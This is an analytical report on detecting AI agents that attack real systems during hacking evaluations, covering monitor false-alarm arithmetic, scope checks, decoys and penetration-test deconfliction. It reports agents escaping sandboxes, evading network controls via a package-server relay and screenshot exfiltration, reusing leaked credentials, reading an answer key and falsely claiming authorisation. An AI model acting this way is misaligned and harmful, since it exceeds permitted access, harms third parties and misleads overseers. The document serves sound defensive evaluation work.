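Some common measures make the problem easy to overlook. Accuracy, the share of all runs that a monitor classifies correctly, is 99.0% for the imagined monitor. A monitor that never raised an alert would score 99.996%, because it would be wrong about only six runs. Erbacher calls accuracy irrelevant to security for this reason. The term "false-alarm rate" can also mislead, because Erbacher found that some papers use it for the share of harmless events that set off an alarm and others for the share of alarms that are false. For the imagined monitor, these figures are 1% and 99.6%, respectively.

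### How far to trust the count of six

Six harmful runs is a minimum, because Anthropic's first search left out the transcripts that contained the seventh case. If the search also missed half of the harmful runs in the set it did cover, the true number is 12, and the imagined monitor's precision doubles to about 0.8%. The set would have to contain about 1,550 harmful runs for the same monitor to reach 50% precision, and an undercount that large is implausible.

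Anthropic later ran a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training tasks unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. One person working full time at 20 minutes per transcript would have needed about 1,500 years to review them. Even a second reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 1% would have passed on about 92,000 harmless transcripts.

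The number of false alarms also depends on how harm is defined. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the break-ins. A developer who wants to be alerted to such actions has a higher base rate of harm than one who cares only about break-ins, and would count as correct some alerts that the other would count as false.

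### The same monitor in AISI's test

AISI's agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. The hypothetical monitor would have flagged nine of those runs and about one of the other 112, so roughly nine in ten alerts would have been correct. A reviewer could have dealt with all the alerts in under four hours.

The base rate also varied between models in this test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs. The only other out-of-scope run was the GPT-5.6 Sol run that AISI reported, so any alert on the remaining five models' 44 runs would have been false.

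| Runs | Harmful runs | Expected correct alerts | Expected false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review: 141,006 | 6 | 5.4 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| AISI, all models: 122 | 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 89% |
| AISI, Mythos 5: 43 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 96% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol: 35 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 73% |
| AISI, five other models: 44 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |

The comparison is rough because AISI counted out-of-scope actions, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. AISI's ten runs were also not fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Still, the gap between 1 in 12 and 1 in 23,500 is far too wide for these differences to change the conclusion.

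Many monitors give each run a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and detections, and no single threshold suits both tests. Suppose both organisations wanted half of their alerts to be correct, with detection still at 90%. AISI could tolerate a false-alarm rate of 8%, about 2,000 times Anthropic's limit. If Anthropic used AISI's threshold, its reviewers would face about 11,300 false alarms. If AISI used Anthropic's threshold and detection fell to 40% as a result, it would miss six of its ten out-of-scope runs to avoid a handful of false alarms.

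Developers do not know the base rate before a test begins, and a new model can change it, as Mythos 5 did. Their best option is probably to set a threshold for each test based on what they know about the model, the task and the internet access, then adjust it as results come in.

A threshold works only if harmful runs tend to score higher than harmless ones, and with current monitors they may not. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alerts that mainstream monitors had raised on agents' runs in two benchmark datasets. Correct and false alerts had similar scores, and no threshold separated them cleanly.

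In the same study, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alerts were for safe runs. These shares are far below 99.6%, but benchmarks often contain an unrealistically large share of unsafe cases. Erbacher mentions a dataset for testing intrusion detectors in which 40% of the items were attacks. If 40% of runs were attacks, the imagined monitor would have a precision of 98%, so a developer who had tested it only on such runs would greatly underestimate the share of false alarms among its alerts on Anthropic's 141,006 runs.

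### How errors add up over a long run

All of these figures are per run, but a live monitor has to judge each action as it happens. Axelsson listed the choice of unit as an unsolved problem for intrusion detection, and it makes a very large difference for agents.

Suppose that a monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of permitted actions, and that its errors are independent. The chance that it raises no false alarm in a run of 1,000 permitted actions is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37, so it would flag about 63% of clean runs at least once. To flag only 1% of them, it could raise a false alarm on at most about 1 in 100,000 permitted actions. To flag only 0.004%, as Anthropic's runs would require, it could raise one on at most about 1 in 26 million.

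Runs of this length are realistic. NSFOCUS's message total for AISI's test works out at about 1,700 messages per run. The older transcripts that AISI scanned were much shorter, at about 100 messages each, based on iTnews's report of close to four million messages in around 40,000 transcripts. A message is not quite the same as an action, since the result of a command may be a message too. If the monitor made errors on 0.1% of messages, it would flag about 10% of the shorter transcripts and more than 80% of the longer ones, even if all of them were clean. Longer runs alone can therefore make a monitor unusable even if it worked tolerably on short tests.

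Detections also add up. If a monitor has a 10% chance of flagging each harmful action and the agent takes 20 of them, the chance of at least one correct alert is about 88%. This can make a monitor look better than it is. One that flagged 0.1% of actions at random would still flag 63% of harmful runs with 1,000 actions. Developers would notice the problem only if they checked which action had set off the alert, or saw that the monitor also flagged 63% of clean runs of the same length.

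Errors are rarely independent, because the actions in a run share a prompt, a target and a way of working. For example, if a fictional company's name resembles a real one, the monitor might flag hundreds of actions in runs against that company and almost none elsewhere. The average is still one false alarm per 1,000 actions, but fewer runs contain one. In the extreme case, the monitor flags either every action in a run or none, and only 0.1% of clean runs contain a false alarm. The real figure would normally lie between 0.1% and 63%, and developers can find it only by testing the monitor on whole runs. Concentrated errors interrupt fewer runs, but they can interrupt every run of one task, and the developer then learns nothing about how the model performs on it.

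Misses can also be correlated, which is worse. A monitor with a 10% chance of catching each harmful action has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20, but only if it judges each action independently. A monitor that has accepted an agent's claim that it is in a simulation, as Anthropic's offline monitor did in one replay, will probably let later actions through for the same reason. If the monitor catches either all 20 actions or none, the chance of catching the run drops to 10%.

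### When the attack itself is permitted

Bayes' theorem has another form, which compares correct alerts with false ones instead of with all alerts:

$$\frac{\text{correct alerts}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of harm before an alert. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a harmful run than a harmless one. For the imagined monitor it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. In Anthropic's runs the odds of harm start at 1 to 23,500, and an alert raises them to about 1 to 260. In AISI's test they start at about 1 to 11, and an alert raises them to 8 to 1.

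A monitor's likelihood ratio depends on the setting and can fall sharply when the setting changes. For example, a cyber classifier might flag 95% of customers' sessions that contain an attack and 0.1% of those that don't (these figures are also invented). Its likelihood ratio would be 950, making it a valuable filter for a public product. In a hacking test, harmful and harmless runs both contain attacks, so the same classifier would flag about 95% of each. Its likelihood ratio would then be 1, and an alert would not change the odds that a run was harmful. A reviewer who opened one of Anthropic's flagged transcripts would have a 1 in 23,500 chance of finding a break-in, the same as for a transcript picked at random.

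Raising the alert threshold might not help, because it would select the attacks that look most dangerous, and attacks on real companies do not necessarily look more dangerous than practice ones. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the agents got into real systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. A permitted attack on a well-defended practice target may require far more sophisticated methods. A detector tuned to sophistication could therefore have a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning that an alert would slightly lower the probability that the agent was attacking a real company.

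Monitors can also have a likelihood ratio close to 1 in experiments. In *SafetyDrift (2026)*, which tries to predict when agents will violate safety rules, an automated judge given three steps of context detected 57.9% of violations and raised false alarms in 47.1% of safe cases, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. The extra context had made the judge flag both safe and unsafe behaviour more often. At AISI's base rate, an alert from such a judge would raise the probability of harm from about 8% to 10%.

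A detector is useful in a hacking test only if it responds to something that permitted attacks lack, such as traffic to an address outside the scope. Developers can also combine detectors, whose likelihood ratios multiply if their errors are independent. Two such monitors with a ratio of 90 each would have a joint ratio of 8,100 if an alert required both to flag a run. Precision on Anthropic's runs would rise from 0.4% to about 26%, while the detection rate would fall from 90% to 81%. If both monitors made their errors on the same runs, the second would add nothing. Two classifiers that look for malicious code would make a poor pair, because the same permitted attacks would set off both.

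## Signals that separate a permitted attack from a real one

What an action targets and who authorized it can distinguish a permitted attack from a real one far better than how dangerous the action looks. Network addresses, login details and new administrator accounts can provide this information, but only if testers design the test so that permitted attacks don't leave the same traces as real ones.

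### Detectors of malicious content

Cyber classifiers flag malicious content such as exploit code, which permitted attacks also contain. Anthropic replayed three of them, built for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, on its July incidents. The classifiers flagged the instructions and more than 40% of the agents' turns. Anthropic leaves such classifiers out of its hacking tests because they flag so much.

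Irregular, the company that built the tests, found the same fault in other products. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag the majority of legitimate offensive actions. An alert from such a tool therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it does little to distinguish a real incident from a permitted attack. Real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in.

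A detector instructed to allow for an exercise can miss real attacks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks the agent's actions before they are carried out. The classifier is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. On the incident transcripts, it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those of the internal research model, which had also broken into a stranger's application. Anthropic suggests that the research model's transcript looked unusually like an ordinary exercise.

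Better instructions would help somewhat. NIST, the US standards agency, found that models reviewing transcripts performed best when given concrete examples of what to flag and what not to flag. But a reviewer can't learn from examples who owns the server at the other end of a connection.

### Checking actions against a written scope

A machine-readable scope lists the permitted targets and actions in a format that software can check. For Harrow Freight, the invented company, it might contain the addresses of the web and mail servers, permission to scan them and guess passwords, a ban on deleting data, and the accounts the agent may use. Software compares each command or connection with the scope and flags anything outside it. The check doesn't depend on how aggressive an attack is, so a permitted attack that takes over the whole mail server raises no alert.

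A list of permitted servers alone is often too coarse to separate a permitted attack from a real one. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 web-hacking tasks with written limits. In one task, the agent logs in to a helpdesk as an ordinary analyst and checks whether it can read a restricted ticket. It may request the ticket directly, but it may not use an internal function that reassigns the ticket to the agent. Both requests go to the same server under the same login. The forbidden request also has the technical form of a request to read a page, so a rule that blocked only writes would let it through. To exclude it, the scope has to name the function or forbid changes of ownership.

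The same experiment shows how many violations an automatic check for submitted flags can miss. In every task, the agent could reach the flag only by breaking the limits, so submitting it proved a violation. An AI judge then read the remaining transcripts with a detailed list of forbidden systems, identities and operations, which the agents never saw. Of the 1,440 runs with written limits, the judge found 331 in which the agent had committed a violation without submitting a flag. In a later audit, the judge had missed none of the 36 violations examined, and its only errors were false alarms. These mattered little there because 13% to 66% of runs contained a violation, depending on the model. At the base rate in Anthropic's tests, false alarms could easily outnumber correct alerts.

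A scope can also leave out what matters most. In AISI's test, described in OpenAI's (2026) post on outside evaluations of its models, the prompt listed the simulated networks that agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it did not explain how agents could use the open internet. A monitor working from that list would have had no entry for GitHub. It would have flagged every tool download if it treated unlisted sites as forbidden, and missed nearly everything that went wrong if it treated them as allowed.

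### Where the traffic goes

A destination check compares the address a connection reaches with the addresses in the scope. It works best on network traffic, because an agent's command may hide the destination inside a script or behind an alias. When the address isn't in the scope, a reviewer can look up its owner through the domain's registration record, the site's security certificate or the cloud account that holds the server.

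Ownership records don't always show who is using a machine. The internal research model's assigned target shared a block of cloud addresses with other customers' machines. When the target went offline, the agent scanned its neighbours, decided that they belonged to other competitors in the exercise, and broke into one. The public record for a cloud address usually names only the cloud provider, so the target and its neighbour could look identical. A scope that listed the whole block would also have let the attack through. The testers would have needed to list individual addresses and keep the list up to date, since a provider can give a freed address to another customer.

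If testers have sealed the network, they don't need to know who owns the systems an agent contacts. Any successful connection to the outside means that something has failed, because a permitted attack cannot produce one. Unsuccessful attempts are weaker evidence because ordinary software often tries to fetch updates, but they can still be useful in context. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and then tried to reach the internet. The company's network controls refused the connection, and the agent found a way around them through the package server. The refused connection was far more suspicious than a failed software update because it came right after a break-out from the sandbox.

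### Logins, privileges and decoys

Agents steal many credentials in a hacking test, but the testers know which ones they planted. Software can compare every credential an agent uses with a list of the planted ones and flag the rest. This would have caught OpenAI's agents using the Hugging Face tokens they found in a public dataset, and Mythos 5 using credentials that had leaked from a security company's scanner. It would also have caught GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's test, reusing a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

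Checking logins against an inventory is also better than checking whether they are valid. On 26 June, OpenAI's agents sent the package server a forged administrator token, and a flaw made the server return a genuine one. The new token would have passed any signature check, but no tester had issued it to an agent. BTW Media, a technology news outlet, suggests single-use credentials, which would make even the second use of a legitimate login suspicious. But an agent can enter an unprotected system without a login, or register its own account instead of using someone else's. The monitor also needs access to decrypted traffic, for instance through a gateway.

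Sensors on a computer can report changes of privilege, such as a new administrator account or a process that gains full control of the machine. How useful these reports are depends on where the sensor is. On a practice target, full control may be the agent's assigned goal, so a sensor there would go off whenever an agent succeeded. On the package server or the machine that hosts the sandbox, no permitted attack should change anyone's privileges. The agents at OpenAI created two administrator accounts on the package server within about 25 minutes of exploiting the flaw, the day before the port sweep alerted anyone. OpenAI is now adding sensors of this kind. They would not have helped in AISI's test, where the agents never attacked the institute's own systems.

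A decoy is a file, account or password whose only purpose is to raise an alert when somebody touches it. OpenAI is adding decoys too, and BTW Media recommends ones that bring in a human. A decoy is useful only where nobody has an innocent reason to touch it. A hacking agent opens every password file it can find, so a decoy on the practice target would keep raising false alarms. Decoys should be placed where no permitted attack goes, such as in the package server's administrator settings.

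*ScopeBench* gives some idea of how much decoys would miss, because its flags worked much like decoys at the end of a forbidden route. Depending on the model, agents handed in the flag in 4.4% to 32.2% of the runs with written limits, well below the estimated violation rates. A decoy that raised an alert when opened would catch more than one the agent had to hand in. But it would still miss agents that crossed the boundary elsewhere, and testers can't put decoys on a stranger's server.

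### Four hard cases

The table lists four tests of these signals, judged from the published accounts: confusion over identical names, open internet access, a relay, and misuse of ordinary services.

| Signal | Real company with the target's name (Anthropic) | Internet access for downloading tools (AISI) | Package server used as a relay (OpenAI) | Malicious code offered through GitHub (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
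| List of permitted addresses | Clear alert | Clear only if the list names each download site | Clear only on the server's outgoing side | No alert if GitHub is on the list |
| Outside traffic in a sealed test | Clear alert | Does not apply | Clear only on the server's outgoing side | Does not apply |
| Login not issued by the test | Alert once the agent used the company's logins | Alert on the reused GitHub token | Clear alert | No alert on accounts the agent made |
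| Change of privilege on the testers' machines | No alert | No alert | Clear alert | No alert |
| Decoy | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |

A real company that shares the fictional target's name is the easiest case to detect, provided that the monitor compares addresses rather than names. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the correct target before it searched for the fictional company's other assets and found the real company. Irregular had given the agents the target's internal addresses, so comparing addresses would have exposed the first connection to the real site. Irregular had checked the name when it built the test but missed the little-known domain. It now wants to recheck names before each run, because someone can register a matching domain at any time. The helpdesk in *ScopeBench* avoids the problem with an address ending in .test, which internet standards reserve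 for testing, but an agent that searches the web for the company's name could still find a real business.

Real attacks are harder to spot when an agent is allowed to download tools, because outside traffic is normal. AISI's GPT-5.6 Sol agent registered accounts with outside network services and made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. A short list of allowed download sites would have blocked this, but such lists can allow more than intended. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, describes a test of the Kimi model by Frontier Security, a US testing firm. The firm's list allowed traffic for package maintenance and blocked most of the web, but left GitHub reachable. Kimi copied the benchmark's files from there and read the answer key. GitHub hosts useful tools, answer keys and strangers' projects under the same domain, so monitors can't tell from the domain alone which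 of these an agent is trying to reach.

When agents send traffic through a relay, a monitor in the wrong place shows only permitted traffic. OpenAI's agents used the package server, which could go online, to fetch web addresses for them. From the sandbox, this looked like a connection to an approved internal service. The requests were much easier to recognise on the server's outgoing side, because a package server has no need to visit a software project's bug tracker, as this one did on 8 July. The agents later made their traffic harder to read as well. In one chain, they had an outside screenshot service load a page that collected data, then recovered the data from the image, where a filter that searched text for leaked passwords would have found nothing.

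Harm done through permitted services leaves the fewest traces. When Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a stranger's GitHub project, it used a site AISI had allowed and accounts it had created. Only its use of Tor looked out of place, and it could have done the same harm without Tor. A monitor could treat writing to a site differently from reading it. Downloading a public tool rarely requires an agent to open an account, post a comment or propose a change, so alerts on those actions should produce few false alarms.

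Content detectors also become useful again if they examine only what the agent sends to outside services. Malicious code is normal on a practice target, but not in a proposed change to a stranger's project. This approach depends on the test providing a safe place for every permitted attack, which the exercise behind Anthropic's PyPI incident may not have done. A document in that exercise contained instructions for the fictional company's employees to install a package that did not exist, and the agent published malware under that name. Anthropic is unsure whether this was the intended solution. If it was, the test needed its own package registry, because publishing the malware on the public one was both the correct answer and a real attack.

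### Building tests that produce clearer alerts

Since August, Anthropic has asked its testing partners to run hacking tests without internet access by default. The only outside connection should go to the model itself, and partners should confirm this before every evaluation. A quick check from the agent's starting machine would have exposed the fault in the Opus 4.7 incident, where that machine had direct internet access. The same check would probably have missed the other two incidents, because the internal research model reached the internet through its targets, which were online, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the exercise.

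Anthropic wants partners to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox before the test. The model first examines the configuration, then tries to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Partners should do this without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The exercise takes time, and Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, but a single undetected opening can affect all of them.

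Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution. Agents tend to look elsewhere when they get stuck, and each detour gives the monitor another ambiguous action to judge. A target can also fail during a run, so checking once at the start isn't enough. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. Testers could pause a run when its target stops responding.

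Giving the agent a working way to quit also helps. The Opus 4.6 agent tried to end its task, but a configuration mistake blocked the command, and the agent tried to quit seven more times. Anthropic later reran the internal research model with an option to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The option worked better early in the task. The model quit within four turns every time when reruns started from the point where it found its target offline, but it quit within ten turns in only 40% of reruns that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real.

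Written limits make the remaining alerts easier to judge, though agents don't always obey the limits. In *ScopeBench*, models stayed within their limits in 34% to 87% of runs, and a casual message worked about as well as a formal brief. Those tasks had no permitted solution, so the models probably broke their limits more often than they would in a solvable test.

Limits can also lose their effect during a long run. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with an added reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The agent stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, 55% when there was one turn in between, and 40% when there were three. These reruns began near harmful actions, so a limit in the original prompt might have prevented the attack from starting. Still, testers shouldn't rely on an instruction the agent read 1,000 actions ago.

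### What stopped Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic also tested whether an agent responds more to signs that a target is real or to signs that the agent lacks permission. The researchers took the transcript in which Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, changed what the model saw, and let it continue. In one version, they added a domain registration record showing that the business was years old. In another, the company's system displayed a notice denying access. In a third, the test's operator told the agent that access was prohibited.

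| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any engagement with the real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Record of a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Notice denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Operator's prohibition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages would fit 48 reruns of each version, so the gap between 69% and 67% would be a single rerun. The record made no difference because the agent already knew the company was real. When asked directly at points during the attack, it agreed that the company was real 89% of the time, but it also claimed to be authorised 75% of the time. Lack of permission affected its behaviour far more, and the operator's prohibition ended all contact.

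This evidence comes from one model in one incident, and Mythos 5 behaved somewhat differently. When researchers added an unmistakable statement that it was contacting a live host on the public internet, it never uploaded the malicious package by its original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. Weaker signs that the internet was real had not changed its behaviour. In the AISI reruns, an explicit ban worked much better than evidence about the victims, which also supports prohibitions.

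A monitor should therefore check for the permission itself. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised the attack, and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. A monitor can similarly check the scope for an entry that covers the target address and the action. If there is none, it can raise an alert without anyone having to judge whether the target looks simulated.

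Prohibitions also make harmful actions rarer, so a larger share of alerts could be false if the monitor's false-alarm rate stayed the same. That rate should normally fall, though, because a clear prohibition leaves fewer borderline actions to flag.

### The cost in realism

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it can underestimate how much a model could help them. This concern is reasonable when testing, for example, how well an agent researches a company before attacking it, but much weaker when testing whether an agent can exploit a flaw in a program the testers supplied.

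Open access can also make the results less accurate. Kimi's score would have reflected its ability to find the answer key, and OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face partly to look for solutions. Testers who want agents to have ordinary tools can copy those tools into the sealed network beforehand. The agent then has no chance to find something unexpected, but testers can treat every outside connection as worth an alert.

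Some measures barely reduce realism. Anthropic's prompts had already told the agents that they were in a simulation, so an obviously fictional .test address would have revealed little more. Banning attacks on third parties also doesn't make the permitted target any easier to break into.

Partial internet access needs care because a service described as a cache may still allow writes. In May, agents used an earlier version of OpenAI's cached internet service to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI now limits high-risk work to a cached service, and only where a specific task needs it. AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges and will require a reason for each grant of internet access.

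Anthropic makes exceptions for tests that need the internet, but first works with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope runs. This check should come first because the monitor has more to do when a test allows more traffic. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of security in such evaluations, argues that an evaluation's security claim should include scope, outgoing connections, privileges, activity records and stop conditions. If those details were published beside a model's score, readers could judge how realistic the test was and how likely its monitor was to notice an attack on a third party.

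## How human attack exercises are kept apart from real attacks

In a penetration test, an organisation hires specialists to look for weaknesses in its systems using the methods of real attackers. Its security staff may see the attack without knowing whether it comes from the testers or from a criminal. To find out quickly, organisations rely on written permission, a few insiders who know about the test, and testers who answer truthfully when asked what they did. Most of this can also be used in tests of AI agents, but an agent's own answer isn't reliable enough to establish whether an attack was part of the test.

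### Permission in writing

Every test should have a written plan, according to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. The plan gives the network addresses that testers may attack and an exclusion list of systems they must leave alone, such as a payroll database. It also covers methods, such as how testers will obtain the passwords they plan to crack. The plan should state any prohibition clearly enough that no one can misread it.

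Some of what testers do, such as breaking into a server, would normally violate the client's policies. The rules of engagement, signed by the head of the test team and the client's senior managers, authorise these actions. Testers can also carry a one- or two-page letter that describes what they may do and names a contact in the client's security group, in case a system's owner challenges them.

If another company runs part of the client's network, that company usually has to agree to the test in writing too. NIST advises testers to check who owns each public IP address on their list before they start, so that a mistake by the client doesn't lead them to attack someone else's systems.

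The plan also records when the testers will work, whom to call in an emergency, and which addresses the attacks will come from. Security staff can then compare a suspicious address with the list. They can also set their detection tools to ignore the testers' addresses, which removes many false alarms but hides attacks by anyone else who gains control of a tester's machine. The plan should specify whether the testers stop if they come across a real intruder, when they may resume, and who decides.

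### The people who know

Security staff know about most penetration tests. For a covert test, senior managers give approval without telling security staff. Covert tests cost more and carry more risk, but they give a better picture of an organisation's everyday security. NIST notes that some organisations appoint a trusted third party to check whether an attack is part of the test before the defenders respond to it.

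The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes tests in which hired attackers, called the red team, spend at least 12 weeks attacking the live systems of a bank or other financial firm. European law requires similar tests from the most important firms, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the terms. The law and its technical standards take precedence over the framework, according to the ECB's (2025) guide for the banks it supervises.

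A control team inside the firm manages the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping it as small as possible, with a lead, a few specialists and usually a senior executive. The firm's other defenders know nothing about the test because, according to the European Commission's regulation, staff who knew would probably be more alert than usual and distort the result.

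Some members of the control team sit at the top of the chain through which staff report incidents, because the team has to hear about every detection. Defenders who notice the red team will probably treat it as a real attacker, and the ECB wants the control team to let them do so, because the test partly measures their response. The control team steps in only if the response would do unwanted damage to the business or involve outsiders. Its lead would pause the test if, for example, the defenders shut down critical servers or filed a police report.

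Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the red team gives the control team a list of its machines, domain names, email addresses and hashes (digital fingerprints of its attack files) before starting, so that the control team can recognise its work. The list can't be complete, because the red team is supposed to improvise when a planned method fails. The two teams meet at least once a week, and ideally every day, which gives the red team a chance to update the list.

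### One suspicious login, step by step

Deconfliction means asking the control team whether a suspicious event belongs to the test. Suppose a bank is eight weeks into a covert test. At 2:10 a.m., an analyst sees a payroll clerk's account log in from an outside address to a payments server the clerk has never used. The analyst doesn't know about the test, so she opens an incident and calls her manager.

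The report goes up the chain to the head of security, who belongs to the control team. He notes the time, account, server and outside address, and finds the address on the testers' list. The match is reassuring, but an intruder could have broken into the testers' machine and attacked the bank from there.

He therefore calls the red team's manager over an encrypted line. He would be wise to ask what the team did on the payments server between 2:00 and 2:15 rather than whether the login was theirs, because a tired manager who knew the team was working on payments might say yes without checking.

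The manager looks in the team's activity log. NIST recommends that a manually kept log include at least the time of each command, the tester's name, the source and target machines, and the tool used. An entry for 2:10 shows that a tester used the clerk's stolen password on that server, so the login belongs to the test. The head of security keeps this to himself and lets the analyst carry on.

If the log has no such entry, the control team should assume the break-in is real. The testers stop work on the affected systems, and the control team's lead can suspend the whole test after consulting the supervising authority's test manager. The defenders' response isn't delayed, because nobody told them to wait.

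| | The testers' log contains the action | The log doesn't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Address on the testers' list** | Part of the test | Possible intruder on the testers' own machine: treat as real |
| **Address not on the list** | Part of the test, from a new machine: update the list | Treat as real |

The most dangerous mistake is to take a real intruder for one of the testers. Suppose instead that the address isn't on the list. The head of security knows that the testers planned to attack the payments system that week, and that they sometimes rent a new server when the bank blocks an old one. He assumes this attack is theirs and, because it's the middle of the night, has the incident closed without calling anyone. The intruder is now on the payments server, and the defenders have been told not to investigate.

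A safer rule is to treat every event as a real attack until an entry in the testers' log accounts for it. A plausible guess or a plan to check later is not enough to dismiss the event.

The bank might discover the mistake after the test, when the defenders compare their records with the testers' report. They have up to ten weeks to do this, so in the example the bank could discover it 14 weeks after the login. The comparison also starts from the testers' actions, so to find an intruder, the defenders would have to look for detections that don't match any of those actions.

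### A test taken for an attack, and the reverse

In August 2018 the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the US Democratic Party's governing body, mistook a test for an attack. Barrow (2018), in *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*, reported that two technology companies alerted the DNC to a website imitating the login page of VoteBuilder, the party's voter database. Bob Lord, the DNC's security chief, and the database's contractor agreed that somebody was preparing to steal passwords. The site's host suspended the account behind it, and the DNC reported the attempt to the FBI.

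By Thursday, investigators had traced the account to a contractor working for the Michigan Democrats, who wanted to test the party's security. MPR News' *DNC says attempted cyberattack wasn't Russia. It was a test from Michigan* (2018) calls the testers volunteers. According to CyberScoop, the Michigan party's chairman confirmed that the party had approved the test, but the DNC, VoteBuilder and their vendors had not.

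So the testers had permission, but only from one organisation among the database's many users. Lord pointed out that people who run such tests are supposed to notify others who might see them. The DNC had no control team to ask, so it was right to treat the website as real. The false alarm took up about two days and caused the DNC some embarrassment, but ignoring a real theft of voter data would have been much worse.

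The opposite doubt, whether a real attack was an exercise, arose on 11 September 2001. The US military's north-eastern air defence sector was taking part in an exercise when air traffic controllers in Boston called about a hijacking. "Is this real world or exercise?" asked Jeremy Powell, who was on duty there. The controllers replied that it was not an exercise. According to *9-11*, a collection of notes by a member of the 9/11 Commission's staff, this call dispelled the doubt within seconds, and the exercises did not interfere with the military's real work that day. Powell could settle the question so fast because the controllers had direct knowledge and answered plainly.

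Defenders did not dismiss a real break-in as a test in either case. That mistake might be less likely to become public, because an organisation that believes its own testers are responsible has little reason to investigate.

### What agent tests can borrow

Two practices from human exercises apply directly to tests of AI agents, namely a written scope and a contact who knows about the test and has the authority to stop it. Having such people available helped AISI shut down its runs quickly. A company that runs many evaluations at once needs such a contact on call for each one.

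Agent tests also need much less secrecy. Defenders can't know about a covert test of a bank because it measures how well they respond. A capability test measures the agent instead, so the developer can tell its security staff everything. But staff who know that an agent is supposed to be hacking have a ready explanation for anything suspicious, and OpenAI's responders may have relied on it on 27 June. The European rules don't address this risk, as they are based on the assumption that staff who know about a test become more alert. Security staff therefore need to know the test's limits as well as its schedule.

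NIST advises that each human tester have a separate account and never share an administrator account. The same rule would help with agents. OpenAI's agents shared a login on the package server, so the login didn't show which run had taken an action. If each run had its own credentials, responders could stop one agent without first working out which of hundreds it was.

A rule about who may restart a test would help too. NIST recommends that testers stop testing during an incident until they have approval to resume. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations two days after it took the compromised server offline. If someone outside the evaluation team had needed to approve the restart, that person might have asked why the agents had attacked the server.

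Outsiders would also benefit from an equivalent of the letter that human testers carry. The GitHub users who recognised AISI's agent as an attacker had nobody to call. Testers who allow internet access could have their gateway add a contact address to outgoing web requests, where the protocol permits it. A criminal could copy the address, so anyone who received such a request should still treat it as hostile until the contact confirmed that it was part of a test. The address could also be lost if the agent sent its requests through a relay.

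### Why asking the attacker fails with agents

Deconfliction with human testers mostly establishes who took an action. If the red team took it, the control team can usually assume it was allowed, because the testers have read the rules and could lose their careers by breaking them. The European Commission requires external red teams to have an experienced manager, at least two other experienced testers, insurance, and references from at least five earlier assignments.

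In an agent test, the developer may know from the start that its own agent took an action but not whether the action was allowed. A list of the testers' addresses then helps little, because permitted attacks and attacks on third parties can come from the same machine. Setting detection tools to ignore that machine would be worse, because it would hide the place where an agent's escape begins.

A human tester who is unsure about the limits can call the client, but agents have tended to decide for themselves, often in their own favour. Claude Opus 4.7 usually claimed to be authorised and dropped the claim only when questioned more specifically, so a control team that asked a general question would probably have received a confident, wrong answer.

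An agent may also answer inaccurately because its record of its own work is wrong. AISI's Mythos 5 agent was working from a misleading summary, and it also gave GitHub users a false answer about its code. An agent's account may still give responders a lead, but they need to check it against records of commands and network traffic.

Software can keep those records more completely than a human tester who types notes between commands. The records also have to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent with monitoring credentials like those OpenAI's agents obtained might be able to alter them.

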